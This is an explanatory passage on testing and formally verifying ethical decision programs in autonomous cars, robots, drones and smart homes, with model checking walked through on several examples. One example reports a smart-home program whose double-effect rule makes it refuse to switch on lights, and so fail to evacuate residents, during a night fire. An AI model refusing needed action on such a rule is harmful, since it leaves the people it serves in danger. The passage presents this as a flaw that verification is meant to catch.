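Logs make such faults much easier to find, and publishing them is the most useful part of the Sheffield tests. They would be more useful if they recorded the harm to each person under every manoeuvre, including those the car rejected, and the source of each number. Someone also has to compare the logs with what the car did. In scene IIIB, for example, the log for the Kantian setting ends with the car steering left, towards the lorry, but the thesis reports that it turned right.

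### Formal verification

Simulation tests only the scenes that somebody thought of. Formal verification instead uses logic to prove that a program always has a certain property. In model checking, a common technique, software checks every possible run of a model of the program and reports any that break the property.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish two kinds of property. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the option the theory ranks as least bad. The second is that the rules themselves are right, which they check by specifying the correct action in particular situations.

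Their example of a correctly applied theory is a robot that tries to stop a person walking into danger. The robot ranks its possible actions by Asimov's three laws: protect people, obey orders, protect itself. The researchers fed the decision program every combination of results for two or three possible actions. Under each law, either action in a pair could be better, or the two could be equal, so two actions and three laws give 27 combinations. The model checker confirmed that the robot broke a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one. Dennis and Fisher point out that this did not show that Asimov's laws were the right ones to use.

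To check the rules themselves, they return to the unmanned aircraft from Dennis and colleagues' 2016 work. The aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its rules rank harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It has up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through the combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft landed on the road only if there was no empty field.

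Rules can look reasonable and still fail such a check. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that follows the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave the lights being on a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. When a fire broke out at night, the residents needed light to find their way out. Turning on the lights was a slightly bad means to a very good end, so the program refused to evacuate the house. They argue that many people would have approved these rules without noticing the problem. The Sheffield concerns could be approved in the same way, since few people would guess from "harm the fewest people" that a car would hit a pedestrian to avoid a parked car.

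The Sheffield program is small enough to check completely. Suppose that each side of the car is free or holds an object, an animal, a vehicle or a pedestrian, and that there are more, fewer or as many passengers as people outside. That gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations for each theory. An engineer could require that:

- the program chooses a manoeuvre in every combination;
- the utilitarian car never chooses a manoeuvre if another has a lower total harm;
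- the egoist car never chooses a manoeuvre if another is safer for its passengers, unless the legal limit applies;
- no car endangers people to spare an animal.

Checking the first requirement would have revealed the gap in the utilitarian procedure before any simulation, and checking the last would have revealed that the car ranks a tree above a dog.

A planner that compares thousands of trajectories can face too many situations to list, but engineers can still verify its final step by proving that it selects the lowest total whatever numbers it receives. Dennis and Fisher think formal verification may not currently be possible for software that learns its ethics entirely from data, which leaves ordinary testing. Neither verification nor testing makes the numbers correct. If the severity table wrongly rates a head-on collision with a lorry as mild, a verified program will choose that collision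 whenever it has the lowest total.
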